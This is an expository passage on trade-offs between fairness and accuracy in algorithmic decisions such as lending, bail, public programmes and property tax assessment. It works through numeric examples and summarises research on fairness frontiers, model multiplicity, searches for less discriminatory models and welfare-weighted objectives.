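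The line is straight only because all the new borrowers have the same score. If scores were spread smoothly, the first few points would cost almost nothing, since the first borrowers added would be just below the break-even score, and each further point would cost more. This matches the general result, used in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), that the frontier is convex. The same paper notes that each fair cut-off is equivalent to setting a different cost of error for each group. When the lender accepts a score of 0.75 in B, it acts as if a default there cost 3 units instead of 4. Managers can discuss whether they are willing to value a loss that way, which is a more concrete question than whether they favour fairness.

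In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the earlier results from exact equality to the whole frontier. They prove that for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier uses a separate cut-off for each group. The frontier's position depends on how the chances of success are distributed in each group, what the decision-maker values, and the fairness measure, but not on how engineers build the system. An auditor could therefore estimate the frontier from the two distributions alone and see how far a company's model falls short of it. The proof covers one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, which combines two.

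Hiding the protected attribute from a model may do little to prevent it from applying different cut-offs to different groups. Wilms and Heitz tested a published method that trains models to balance accuracy against equal selection rates, using census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When the method aimed for a smaller gap in selection rates, it still selected people from the two groups at different levels of estimated probability without access to the protected attribute, apparently because other inputs were related to group membership. Its rules resembled the theoretical ones, but with blurred cut-offs and lower accuracy. US courts would probably apply their strictest review to explicit racial cut-offs, but a trained model can contain similar cut-offs that nobody wrote down.

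### Fair rules that pass over the best candidates

For some fairness measures, the frontier includes rules that select the people with the lowest chances of success. This happens when a decision helps some of the people selected and harms others. Wilms and Heitz illustrate this with invented data that could describe a medical treatment. Treatment has a benefit of 1 for a sick person and a harm of 1, through side effects, for a healthy person. The provider gains 1 from each correct treatment and loses 0.5 from each mistaken one, so if it considered only its own gain, it would treat anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of being sick. The fairness measure is the gap between the two groups' average benefit.

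One way to narrow the gap is to lower the average benefit in the group that is doing better. At first, the provider loses least by treating more people in that group who are probably healthy, which harms them. Once it treats everyone in the group, it can lower the average further only by leaving people out. If it leaves out a patient who is certain to be sick, it loses 1 and the group's total benefit falls by 1. If it leaves out someone with a 60% chance of being sick, it loses 0.4 but the benefit falls by only 0.2, so it loses twice as much for the same reduction. The provider therefore loses least by withholding treatment from the patients who need it most. In the example, rules of this kind made up most of the frontier once the gap was below 0.18.

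Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had already found the same pattern for equal positive predictive value. In one invented example, a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so the lender breaks even at a score of 0.3. One group is a tenth of the size of the other and has a higher base rate of repayment. Under this constraint, the most profitable rule gives a repayment rate of 56% among borrowers in both groups. That is below the small group's base rate, so the rate would be too high even if the lender accepted everyone in that group. The lender reaches 56% by refusing the group's best applicants, because it would lose far more business by setting a stricter cut-off in the large group.

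Few people would call either rule fair. But some measures reward any reduction in the gap between groups, and an optimiser will shrink the gap in whichever way reduces its main objective least. If the medical provider were scored on how well the worse-off group is doing, harming the other group would not improve its score. An organisation that trains a complex model on a gap measure might not notice that the model has learned such a rule, so it should check who gains and who loses within each group as well as the averages.

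### What happens when people respond

All these losses are estimated from recorded outcomes, and biased records can inflate the estimates. If B's applicants with a score of 0.75 really repay 80% of the time, the 257 extra loans cost the lender nothing. The estimates also assume that a decision rule doesn't change how people behave, which is a strong assumption in criminal justice, where punishment is partly meant to deter.

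Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, drop this assumption. In their model, people decide whether to commit a crime, and a court then sees imperfect evidence and decides whom to punish. The true positive rate (TPR) is an offender's chance of punishment, and the false positive rate (FPR) is an innocent person's. Someone offends if:

TPR − FPR ≤ (gain from crime − value of the lawful alternative) / penalty

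The left-hand side is how much more likely punishment becomes if the person offends. The right-hand side varies between people, and its distribution may differ between groups, for example because one group has worse job prospects. The court cannot change the right-hand side, so it minimises crime by making the left-hand side as large as possible in each group.

Suppose that evidence comes in three strengths and depends only on what a person did.

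| Evidence | Offenders | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 25% | 30% |
| Weak | 15% | 60% |

If the court punishes only on strong evidence, offending raises a person's chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%. If it also punishes on medium evidence, offending raises that chance by only 45 points, from 40% to 85%. The first rule therefore deters more in every group. A court that aims only to minimize crime will use it for everyone, which also gives the groups equal true and false positive rates.

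Using a single cut-off on the probability of guilt can deter crime less in the group that offends more. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another offend, and the court punishes anyone who is more likely guilty than not. Suppose also that medium evidence implies a 56% chance of guilt in the first group and 17% in the second. The court would then punish on medium evidence only in the first group. Members of that group would face a higher risk of punishment even if they obeyed the law, so they would have less reason to obey it.

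This result seems to contradict the Broward County findings because the two analyses answer different questions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues take each defendant's risk as given and ask whom to detain, whereas Jung and colleagues ask which rule leads the fewest people to offend. Their answer assumes that people respond rationally to the rule, that the court sees evidence about each group equally often, and that the evidence depends on what people did and not on their group. They concede that the last two assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. The result still holds if police inspect one group more often, provided the error rates are calculated among the people inspected. But if the evidence is more reliable for one group, the rule that minimises crime may not equalise the error rates.

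The model fits a trial or a tax audit better than a bail hearing. A bail score is based on a defendant's age and record, and nothing the defendant does later can change the score the judge has already seen. Also, in the model, punishing an innocent person matters only because it weakens deterrence. The model therefore doesn't show that Broward County could have equalized error rates without a tradeoff, though it does refute the general claim that equalizing them must reduce safety.

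Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, also let the institution vary the penalty. In their design, a classifier first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising some decisions. The institution then adjusts the penalties until both groups offend at the same rate. Once base rates are equal, positive predictive values are equal too, so the criteria no longer conflict. But people who receive the same decision may face different penalties because of their group. Fines that rise with income are a familiar version of this, though a fine that depended on race would be much harder to defend.

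Loans can also change how creditworthy later applicants are. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) model borrowers whose scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. They take lending rules from the frontier for the original population and compare them again on the population each rule produces. Using FICO credit score data, they found that rules with only a small weight on fairness could leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group worse off than fairer rules would. This happens when people at the break-even point are, on average, better prospects after getting a loan than after being refused one.

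In the lending example, the repeat loans described earlier similarly make it profitable to approve all 700 applicants with a score of 0.75, which shrinks the gap in true positive rates from 28 percentage points to 12. To close the remaining gap, the lender would have to lend to B's applicants with a score of 0.4 or turn away profitable borrowers in A.

A lender's gain over time does not always mean borrowers are better off. Valdrighi and colleagues found that when the lender's loss depends on prediction errors, a fairer rule can look better because borrowers' chances of repaying have fallen under it. People who are very likely to default are easy to classify, so the lender makes fewer mistakes about them.

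## When disparities can be cut at little or no cost

The Pareto frontier consists of the best rules that the available information allows, but few organisations have such a rule. Most use a model that their engineers trained on limited data. They can often change that model to reduce a disparity without losing profit or accuracy, and sometimes they can improve both.

### Many models with the same accuracy

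So far, the lender in the example has known each applicant's true chance of repaying. Suppose instead that it estimates these chances from past loans, and that its model underrates 100 of the 900 applicants with a 90% chance, so the lender refuses them. Each loan would have earned 0.5 units on average, so profit falls by 50 units whichever group these applicants belong to, but the effect on the gap in approval rates depends on their group.

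| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true chances | 600 | 300 | 30 points | 61.25% | 450 |
| Misses 100 people in A | 500 | 300 | 20 points | 57.25% | 400 |
| Misses 100 people in B | 600 | 200 | 40 points | 57.25% | 400 |

The last two rows illustrate model multiplicity, in which many models perform equally well overall but treat people differently. Training usually involves chance, since the program may draw a random sample of the records or process them in random order. Choosing other inputs or another type of model also changes the result. A limited set of records doesn't determine how to score every borderline applicant, so many models fit the records about equally well but score those applicants differently. The training loss normally doesn't measure approval rates, so training doesn't favour the models with smaller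 gaps.

This is consistent with the theorem that the best rule under a fairness constraint earns less than the best rule without one. The lender's frontier includes a profit of 425 with a 20-point gap and a profit of 400 with a 10-point gap. Both imperfect models lie inside the frontier, so the lender can switch from the model with a 40-point gap to the one with a 20-point gap without losing profit. The switch does affect applicants, as 100 good applicants in A lose their loans and 100 equally good applicants in B gain them.

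Making the model more accurate could also undo the gain. If the lender learned to recognise the 100 people it had missed in A, profit would rise to 450 and the gap would widen from 20 points to 30.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out how good a model must be before equal selection rates must reduce profit. A lender with perfect foresight would lend to all 1,495 repayers and earn 1,495 units, with a gap of 11.5 points in selection rates. The cheapest way to close the gap would be to refuse 115 repayers in A, which would reduce earnings to 1,380. For any model that earns 1,380 or less, some set of approvals earns at least as much and has no gap. The lender earns only 450, so such a set exists in its case.

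So a firm can't defend a disparity by claiming that a fairer option is mathematically impossible. But the fairer option may require a model that can tell who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues warn that such a model may not be available. With only the original scores, equalizing approval rates still costs the lender 75 units.

### Four public programs

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) was an early test in real programs. The researchers had built models for three government agencies, and they added a fourth case, a hypothetical assistance program, using public data from the fundraising site DonorsChoose.

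| Program | Whom or what the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | White, Black and Hispanic people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings at risk of serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of leaving school | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
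| Help with school fundraising | 1,000 projects at risk of missing their goal | Schools with more and less poverty |

Each program had a fixed number of places, so the researchers measured accuracy as precision among the people selected. They measured fairness as equal opportunity because the programs offer help. Before any adjustment, the disparities in true positive rates ranged from 50% in Johnson County to as much as 250% in El Salvador.

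The adjustment gives each group its own cut-off. Using past cases, the researchers ranked the people in each group by score and calculated what share of the group's true positives they would have reached by each point in the ranking. They then went down all the rankings together, keeping those shares equal, until they had filled every place. They applied the resulting number of places for each group to a later set of cases to see whether the shares stayed equal.

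The adjustment largely worked, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any program. In Johnson County, the models chosen without adjustment were 40% to 100% more likely to identify a white person who would return to jail than a Black person who would. The adjustment brought the two rates close to equal. Results for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the cases, varied more between periods.

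Multiplicity alone would not have been enough in Johnson County, because every one of the wide range of models that Rodolfa and colleagues trained had a significant disparity before adjustment. They also tried picking the best model for each group separately, but this worked less well for Hispanic people, apparently because a model can look good on a small group by luck.

They suggest that scarcity helps explain why the loss is small. When a program can select only a few people, the next candidates in every group are nearly as likely to need help as those already selected, so moving places between groups barely changes how many of the people selected need help. The same is true in the lending example. If the lender has money for only 450 loans and picks at random among the applicants with a score of 0.9, it will approve about 300 people in A and 150 in B. Approving 242 and 208 instead makes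 the true positive rates equal, and 90% of borrowers still repay.

If the lender has money for 900 loans and has to make all of them, it runs out of applicants in B with a score of 0.9. It then has to replace about 127 of A's best applicants with people in B who score 0.75. The share repaid falls only from 90% to 87.9%, but profit falls from 450 to 355 because each default costs so much. A one-point change in precision may well be negligible on an outreach list of 500, where it means five people, but it would change this lender's profit by 10%.

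### Better data and property taxes

US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. The estimates tend to be too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) study this in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, using 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023 that cover about 95% of counties. By one standard measure, 98% of the counties taxed cheap homes more heavily than expensive ones, relative to their value.

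Another measure of the problem is the price-related differential, which divides the average ratio of estimate to price by the ratio of total estimates to total prices. Suppose a home that sells for $100,000 is estimated at $120,000, and one that sells for $500,000 is estimated at $450,000. Their ratios are 1.2 and 0.9, which average 1.05. The estimates total $570,000 and the prices $600,000, a ratio of 0.95. Dividing 1.05 by 0.95 gives 1.11, and anything above 1.03 means that cheap homes bear too much of the tax.

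Much of the unfairness comes from limited data. An assessor who knows little about a house has to value it near the local average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. Better information should therefore make assessments both more accurate and fairer.

Smith and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared a model that used three features of each house with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added public Census data on each neighbourhood to the counties' existing estimates. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those. In most counties, however, the extra data made no clear difference, and the first comparison started from a deliberately crude model.

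Under the unusual definition of fairness used here, a perfect estimate of every home's value would also be perfectly fair, whereas perfect predictions would not guarantee equal approval rates. The result fits Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, in which error and total unfairness fall together, although that identity concerns groups rather than cheap and expensive homes.

Even with property taxes, it matters which homes' estimates the assessor corrects. Owners who think their estimate is too high can appeal, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can make the estimates more accurate on average while shifting more of the tax onto cheap homes. Smith and colleagues also concede that counties whose methods are already very good might face a trade-off.

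### Neighbourhood data in Broward County

Neighbourhood data had a very different effect on predictions of reoffending. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) matched the COMPAS scores of 4,775 men in Broward County with the census areas where they lived. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Jabri estimated how much of each score was associated with features of the area, such as its poverty rate and racial makeup. Jabri then subtracted that part and labelled about as many men high risk as before.

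| | Original scores | Neighbourhood part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Correct predictions, Black men | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct predictions, white men | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, white men | 21.9% | 27.1% |

The neighbourhood part of the scores added three correct predictions per 1,000 men but widened the gap in false positive rates from about 20 percentage points to 29. It also made predictions for Black men slightly worse. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would have kept it.

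Jabri's method can't show that COMPAS uses addresses. The neighbourhood part may also reflect answers to questions about a defendant's friends, which Jabri could not see. Narrowing the gap would also have given a high-risk label to more white men who did not reoffend. Still, the study gives a court a reason to ask what each input contributes, because neighbourhood added almost nothing to predictions of who would be arrested. Census data, by contrast, were quite useful to assessors for estimating house prices in some counties.

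### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An organisation can look for a fairer model deliberately instead of relying on luck. US discrimination law gives firms a reason to, because it can hold them liable for rejecting a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same business aim with a smaller disparity. The basic search has four steps:

1. Set a floor for profit or accuracy, and discard any model that falls below it.
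2. Train many models, changing the random seed, the sample of records, the inputs or the type of model.
3. Measure the gap in selection rates on cases kept out of training, and keep the model with the smallest.
4. Stop when another model is unlikely to be worth its cost.

There was no agreed rule for when a firm should stop searching, and critics objected that it could search forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The firm decides how large a cut in the gap would justify the cost of training one more model, and stops when the expected cut from the next model is smaller than that. The expected cut is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm doesn't know either number, but it can calculate an upper limit for each.

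After t models, where t is at least 2, the limit on the chance of an improvement is:

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here α is the risk the firm will accept of getting a wrong answer. With α at 5%, the limit after 60 models is 11.3%. Simple reasoning gives a much lower figure, since the 61st model has a one in 61 chance of being the best of 61 similar models. The limit is higher because it has to cover unlucky runs and hold for a firm that checks the results after every model and chooses when to stop.

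The improvement can't be larger than the current gap, because a gap can't shrink below zero. If the lender's best model has a gap of 20 points after 60 attempts, the expected cut from the next model is at most 11.3% of 20, or 2.3 points. Suppose the lender will train another model only if the expected cut is at least one point. If the best gap stayed at 20, the lender would stop after about 160 models. If it could also assume that better models are rarer than worse ones, the average improvement would be at most half the gap, and it would stop after about 70.

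Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages, using three common types of model. They trained thousands of models for each combination so they could compare the true gains with the rule's limits. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy mostly varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each new one cut the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. The rule is conservative, so it generally stopped tens of models after the ideal point, and later still on the mortgage data.

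These figures may make the method look better than it is. Each model was trained on only 3,000 cases, while lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions. With more data, models should differ less by chance, so a large lender might gain less from retraining. Each of its models would also cost far more to train than the $0.00004 the researchers estimate for theirs.

The stopping rule also covers only the training process the firm chose to repeat. A firm that changes only the random seed may stop after 100 models and never learn that dropping one input would have reduced disparities more. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing different types of model early, as a cheap addition to fine-tuning one type. A firm can use the stopping rule to decide when to switch from repeating one process to trying another.

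Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the fairest model is, in general, NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast. But they also prove that a firm with full information about its applicants could quickly find a model almost as fair. If the law asks only for significant improvements, the difficulty of finding the fairest model is a weak excuse for not making them. Real firms do not have full information, so the proof is weaker evidence of how close they can come.

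### Whether the gap stays closed

When a model is chosen for its small gap on test data, the small gap may be partly due to chance. Suppose the lender has 100 models that all have a true gap of 30 points, and tests each on a new sample of 1,000 applicants from each group. The measured gaps will typically vary by about two points either way. The smallest of the 100 will be around 25 points, but that model's gap on the next applicants will be about 30. If the models are tested on the same applicants, their chance errors tend to be similar, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it would not disappear.

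Laufer and colleagues measured this by training models on one part of their data, choosing the model with the smallest gap on a second part, and testing it on new people in a third. They searched among up to 100 models at a time and repeated each search 2,000 times. On census data about incomes, the chosen model's gap on new people was smaller than the average candidate's in every version of the test, by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points. Utility also rose for random forests, one type of model, but fell for logistic regression, which is not surprising because the search set no minimum for performance.

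On a small German credit dataset, none of the reductions in disparity was statistically significant. The search picked the model that was fairest on new people less than 2% of the time, while a random choice among the 100 models would pick it 1% of the time. The dataset had few cases and the disparities were small to begin with, so there was little to find. A lender with such a dataset would do better to collect more data than to train more models.

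Even a sound search will sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer. In the random forest tests on the income data, the search missed the fairest candidate more than 60% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore doubt that courts should punish a firm merely because it considered and rejected such a model.

The same problem arises when someone challenges a model already in use. A challenger who has the records can always build a rule that looks perfect on them. For example, the rule could approve exactly the past applicants who repaid, so that it appears perfectly accurate, and every recent applicant, so that it shows no disparity. Such a rule would be useless for deciding on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge how an alternative is likely to perform in future. They suggest being more suspicious of complicated models than of simple ones, because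 complicated models memorise their data more easily.

### The claim that the trade-off is a myth

Some scholars reject the idea of a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy measures only how well a model predicts the recorded outcome. An employer that wants good employees may train a model to find applicants who resemble the people it hired before. If past hiring was biased, a fairness constraint could make the model worse at predicting that resemblance but better at finding good employees. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, similarly argue that some fairness measures do not have the drawbacks that policy debates assume.

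This effect can be large for the lender whose records understate repayment in B. The records give B's best 300 applicants a 72% chance of repaying, which implies that lending to them would lose 120 units. Their real chance is 90%, so lending to them would earn 150. A constraint that made the lender approve them would therefore be profitable, even though the records predict a loss.

A constraint can also overcorrect, as Cofone acknowledges. If the lender had to match A's approval rate of 60%, it would approve another 300 people in B whose real chance of repaying is 75%, and lose 75 of the 150 units it had gained. To decide how far to correct for biased records, a lender needs some estimate of the size of the bias.

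Cofone accepts that a trade-off can exist if the recorded outcome closely tracks the real one, it is not biased, and the fairness criterion does not itself refer to accuracy. The last condition is doubtful, because a criterion that requires equally good predictions for each group can still make predictions worse overall. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, so by Cofone's reasoning it can't conflict with accuracy, but it can. For example, a lender that aims only for accuracy and uses a cut-off of 0.5 might approve 95% of A's repayers and 83% of B's. Equalising these rates with the least loss of accuracy would mean making about 214 more loans to people in B with a score of 0.4, most of whom would default, and accuracy would fall from 78.75% to 76.6%.

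Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) are more sceptical. They accept that some systems can improve on one social goal without harming others, but only up to a point, and they criticise regulators for demanding many kinds of fairness without saying which should take priority. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had proved why this limit exists by comparing the best possible rules for a given outcome and given information. Rodolfa, Smith and their colleagues instead started from models in ordinary use, and Cofone questions whether the outcome is the right one to measure.

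A lender could face each of these situations in turn. It might first find a model with a smaller disparity and the same profit, then run out of such models and have to give up profit to reduce the disparity further. It would then need to check its records before trusting any estimate of the lost profit.

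## Objectives that give up effectiveness for other values

A lender that can no longer help its borrowers without reducing its profit can still choose to earn less for their sake. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil makes the best-known case for such choices in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). She argues that every model contains somebody's definition of success, and gives her family's dinners as an example. She judges a meal by how much her family enjoys it, how much they eat and how healthy it is. If her children were in charge, success might mean ice cream at every meal. A government trying to feed the family as cheaply as possible might aim to keep them just above starvation.

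She writes that businesses often overlook this choice because rising revenue looks like proof that the model works. In a talk covered in Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O’Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), she described online advertising for for-profit colleges, some of which had low graduation rates and left poor students deep in debt. The advertising succeeded for Google and the colleges, which made a lot of money, but not for the students or the taxpayers who funded them.

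O'Neil wants people who build models to put better values into them, which she says will sometimes mean "putting fairness ahead of profit". The LitCharts study guide to her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* quotes this line and a passage where she points to the presumption of innocence. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free because they care more about not convicting innocent ones.

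In *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, O'Neil describes a group in California that wanted to predict which reports of child abuse needed a visit from a caseworker. A false alarm could end with a child being taken from a safe home, and a missed case could leave a child with an abuser. She doesn't think data scientists should decide alone how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. In her view, their job is to turn that decision into code and check that the system keeps to it. She contrasts this with an Australian welfare agency that went from sending 20,000 letters a year about suspected overpayments to 20,000 a month. Its method wrongly assumed that people earned the same amount all year, and she argues that the agency pursued savings with little regard for the harm its errors did.

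### The critics, and O'Neil ten years on

Some reviewers thought O'Neil was too hard on the pursuit of profit. The consultant Eric Siegel, in INFORMS's *Disarming ‘Weapons of Math Destruction’* (2017), argues that many models built for profit do more good than harm, citing spam filters and better search results. He also points out that O'Neil's book says a harmful model can become beneficial if its objective changes.

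In *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, Collins (2017) objects that O'Neil concentrates on the people whom models hurt and overlooks those they help. One of O'Neil's examples is ZestFinance, a payday lender that could typically charge 60% less than the industry standard because it used every clue to creditworthiness it could find, including whether applicants used capital letters correctly. O'Neil complains that people with poor spelling pay more. Collins replies that they probably still pay less than they would elsewhere, and that banning such clues would take cheap loans away from other poor borrowers.

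In a reply published with O'Neil's essay, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute asks who should pay for fairness. O'Neil's book criticises car insurers for charging more to people in high-crime areas. Sanchez accepts that society may owe these people help, but doesn't see why insurers should provide it by ignoring a real risk. A public subsidy could help the same people and leave prices accurate. This is a good reason to prefer a subsidy where one is available, but it does little for people where the government offers none.

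In the Super Data Science Podcast interview *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), O'Neil says she worries that algorithmic systems are secret, that nobody is responsible for their mistakes and that people can't opt out. She says complexity was never the main danger. Some of the risk scores that judges use are just questionnaires with the points added up. She says the systems she wrote about in 2016 are still in use and still harmful.

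Her auditing firm now builds what she calls cockpits, sets of measurements covering everything that might go wrong with a system. To build one, an organisation has to define what "wrong" means. She also thinks organisations should run a new algorithm alongside the human process it would replace and compare the two, the comparison Collins asked for.

In one of her early cases, working for the Illinois attorney general, she calculated that a payday lender's compulsory insurance raised the true interest rate on its loans above 500% a year, when the legal limit was about 36%. The lender had to pay customers back, but nobody kept tracking the rate after the case. She would like every lender to publish its true rate each quarter.

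### Profit plus a weighted benefit

None of this tells a lender how much profit to give up. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, set the problem out as a calculation. Each person has two scores, the profit the organisation expects from selecting them and the benefit they can expect from being selected. The organisation selects everyone for whom:

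(1 − α) × profit + α × benefit ≥ 0

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − α turns the left-hand side into profit + w × benefit, where w = α/(1 − α) is the welfare weight, the amount of profit that one unit of benefit is worth. The weight is 1 when α is 0.5 and 4 when α is 0.8. As the weight rises from zero, the rule moves along the Pareto frontier from the most profitable rule towards the most beneficial one.

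Suppose that borrowers in the lending example gain 1 unit from a loan they repay and lose 2 from one they default on. The lender, as before, gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default.

| Score | Profit per loan | Benefit per loan | Weight needed to justify lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | None |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 | No weight is enough |

If the weight on borrowers' welfare is below 1, the lender approves the same 900 people as before. Above 1, it also approves the 700 applicants with a score of 0.75, so its profit falls from 450 to 275 and borrowers' total welfare rises from 630 to 805. Applicants with a score of 0.4 never get a loan, because a loan would, on average, hurt both them and the lender. The break-even formula from earlier becomes (4 + 2w)/(5 + 3w), which falls from 0.8 towards two-thirds as the weight w grows.

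Siegel's point holds for this lender. Pursuing profit alone already gives its borrowers 78% of the most they could get, because defaults hurt both sides. By contrast, the lender described earlier that earns late fees from defaulters makes 0.1 units on each applicant with a score of 0.4, who loses at least 0.8 on average. In most of O'Neil's examples, as with this second lender, customers lose when the business gains.

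As on the fairness frontier, the first gains usually require the smallest sacrifice. Rolf and colleagues illustrate this with 39,817 YouTube videos. They based each video's engagement score on its number of views, and its quality score on another team's estimate of how likely it was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the selection with the most engagement, they could raise average quality by 1.1% while losing 0.1% of engagement. At an α of 0.8, a gain of only 0.3% in quality meant losing 5.2% of engagement.

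The experiment used past view counts, so it can't show how viewers would respond to a different selection. The researchers also compared the estimated frontier with 541 hand-labelled videos and found a similar shape. They describe this check as probably optimistic, because the quality scores came from a model trained on the same videos.

### When the benefit is hard to measure

A lender records its profits in its accounts but usually has to guess how much a loan helps the borrower. Rolf and colleagues show that, when borrower benefit has weight α, the combined objective falls short of its best possible value by at most (1 − α) times the average error in the profit scores plus α times the average error in the benefit scores. Raising α therefore makes the lender rely more on the benefit scores, which are usually the less accurate of the two.

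They tested the effect of poor estimates with data on abalone, an edible shellfish. A fishery wants abalone with plenty of meat, but it does less damage if it takes older ones and leaves the young to grow. With only 33 animals to learn from, 1% of the training data, the method still found useful trade-offs between profit and sustainability. With 16, the estimates of sustainability were so bad that giving them any weight would have reduced the fishery's profit and made the harvest less sustainable.

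A consistent mistake can do the same. If the lender wrongly assumed that defaulting does borrowers no harm, any weight above 5 would lead it to approve all 2,000 applicants. Borrowers' welfare would then be 485, lower than under the profit-only rule.

Errors matter less when profit and benefit tend to be correlated, because a good profit score then also helps predict benefit. In lending, both depend largely on whether the borrower repays, so a good model of repayment gives the lender much of what it needs to estimate both.

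### Fairness constraints as hidden weights

Rolf and colleagues prove that a fairness constraint, besides changing the implied cost of errors, amounts to a set of benefit scores. A lender that maximises profit subject to demographic parity behaves as if loans to the disadvantaged group did good and loans to the other group did harm. In the lending example, the constraint has the same effect as adding 0.25 units to the value of every loan to group B and subtracting 0.25 from every loan to group A. Loans to B's applicants with a score of 0.75 then just break even.

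The adjustment does not depend on whether a loan helps the borrower. In B, a loan to someone with a 40% chance of repaying receives the same bonus as a loan to someone with a 90% chance. A constraint meant to protect B can therefore lead the lender to make loans that leave B worse off.

### How equal approval rates can backfire

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this problem by following what happens to borrowers after the decision. As in Valdrighi and colleagues' later model, credit scores rise when borrowers repay and fall when they default. Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that gets loans, which they call an outcome curve. The curve rises while the lender is approving people who will probably repay, then falls as the lender starts approving people who probably won't.

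The table traces this curve for group B, using borrowers' gains and losses in place of changes in credit scores.

| Share of B approved | How the lender gets there | B's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Highest profit | 210 |
| 60% | Demographic parity at the lowest cost | 285 |
| 70% | Everyone with a score of 0.75 or more | 310 |
| 90% | Matching A's approval rate under a cut-off of 0.5 | 150 |
| 100% | Lending to everyone | 70 |

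A lender with a cut-off score of 0.5 approves 90% of applicants in group A and 70% in group B. To raise B's approval rate to 90% as well, it has to lend to 200 more people in B, who have a score of 0.4 and lose a total of 160 units of welfare. B's welfare falls to 150, below the 210 it had when the lender cared only about profit.

Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, and in the example it begins once the lender approves more than 82.5% of B. Active harm means the loans leave the group worse off than no loans would. That would happen at a 90% approval rate if borrowers lost 3 units from a default instead of 2, because B's welfare would then be −100. Maximising profit can't cause active harm as long as defaults are worse for the lender than for the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment. This assumption is reasonable for a bank that loses the money it lent, but it doesn't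 hold for the lender that makes its money from late fees.

Demographic parity is more likely to harm the protected group when that group is small. Suppose a default costs the lender only 2.5 units, so that applicants with a score of 0.75 are profitable and the lender approves 90% of A and 70% of B. With 1,000 people in each group, the cheapest way to equalise the rates is to refuse 200 more people in A, which costs the lender 25 units and hurts A without helping B. Raising B's rate would cost 220 units. But if B had only 100 applicants, raising its rate would cost just 22, so the lender would approve 20 more people in B, each with a score of 0.4. That would cut B's welfare from 31 to 15 without helping A.

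Equal opportunity can fail in the opposite way, by giving the disadvantaged group fewer loans than it would get without the constraint. Suppose B still had 300 applicants with a score of 0.9, but the other 700 had only a 10% chance of repaying. At a cut-off of 0.8, the lender would approve 79% of B's repayers and 67% of A's, despite approving half as many people in B as in A. To equalise the two rates at the lowest cost, it would refuse about 47 of B's best applicants. Liu and colleagues trace this result to large inequalities within the disadvantaged group.

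These results show that fairness constraints can do harm, but not that they usually do. In the main lending example, demographic parity raises group B's welfare from 210 to 285. Liu and colleagues also prove that constraints are less likely to harm a group when the lender underestimates its scores, because the lender was making too few loans to that group before the constraint. The lender with faulty records for group B underestimates scores in this way.

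They suggest aiming at the outcome directly. The lender decides how much profit it will give up, then uses that budget to raise the disadvantaged group's welfare as much as possible. With a budget of 50 units, it could lend to 200 more people in B and raise the group's welfare to 260. With a budget of 100, it could raise welfare to the maximum of 310, and would then stop even if money was left.

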